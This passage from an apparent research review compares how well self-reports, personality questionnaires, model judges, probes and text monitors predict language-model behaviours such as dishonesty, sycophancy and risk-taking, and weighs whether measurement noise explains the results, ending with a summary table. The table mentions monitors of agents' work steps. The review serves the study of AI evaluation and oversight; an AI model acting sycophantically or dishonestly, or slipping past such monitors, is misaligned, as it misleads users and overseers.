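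The study also compares two questionnaires on the same outcomes. The first, based on a psychological model called the Theory of Planned Behavior, asks about intentions and attitudes toward the specific behavior. The second, the Big Five, measures broad personality traits. Within a single conversation, the first questionnaire's correlations were 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking, while no Big Five trait exceeded 0.07. For noise to explain this gap, the Big Five's reliability would have to be about 1%, 2% and 10% of the first questionnaire's, respectively.

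Figures this low are possible here, though they would be implausible in a comparison of different people or different models. The specific questionnaire comes in opposing versions, such as cautious and gain-seeking play in a card game, so there are real differences between runs to predict. There is little to make 54 runs of one model answer general personality questions differently, so most of the variation in their scores could be random. Kocielnik and colleagues have good evidence that the Big Five can't predict how one model's behavior will change from run to run. They would need a separate test to show whether it can predict which of several models will behave worse, and the scores would have a different reliability in that comparison.

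The table summarizes the comparisons. "Order" means the ranking of the signals or, for the harm benchmarks, the finding that they agree poorly on some categories.

| Study | Units | Main figures | Treatment of reliability | Could noise change the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 25 models | Self-report 0.09, model judges 0.51, against human ratings | Estimated for signal and outcome; full correction | No |
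| Blandfort and Pawar | 7 to 33 conditions per correlation | Self-report 0.04, other models' behavior 0.53 | Threshold of 0.5 for the outcome; outcome-only correction | No |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Steps in agents' work | Probe 0.987 and 0.980, text monitor 0.977 and 0.976 (AUROC) | Error rate estimated for training labels | Yes, if the monitor is moderately noisy |
| Denamganaï | 96 and 93 conversations | Gain of 92–100% from transcripts, 12–25% from explanations | Floor from shuffled evidence | Very unlikely |
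| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | 13 models | Agreement from 0.29 (privacy) to 0.85 (adult content) | No estimate, no correction | Sampling noise could explain part of the weak agreement |
| Andric | 24 models | Self-report 0.36, word associations 0.22 | No estimate, no correction | Not noise from reruns, but there are too few models to rank them |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | About 54 runs per model and task | Specific questionnaire up to 0.67, Big Five up to 0.07 | Consistency between arrangements | Possibly, as the Big Five may hardly vary within one model |
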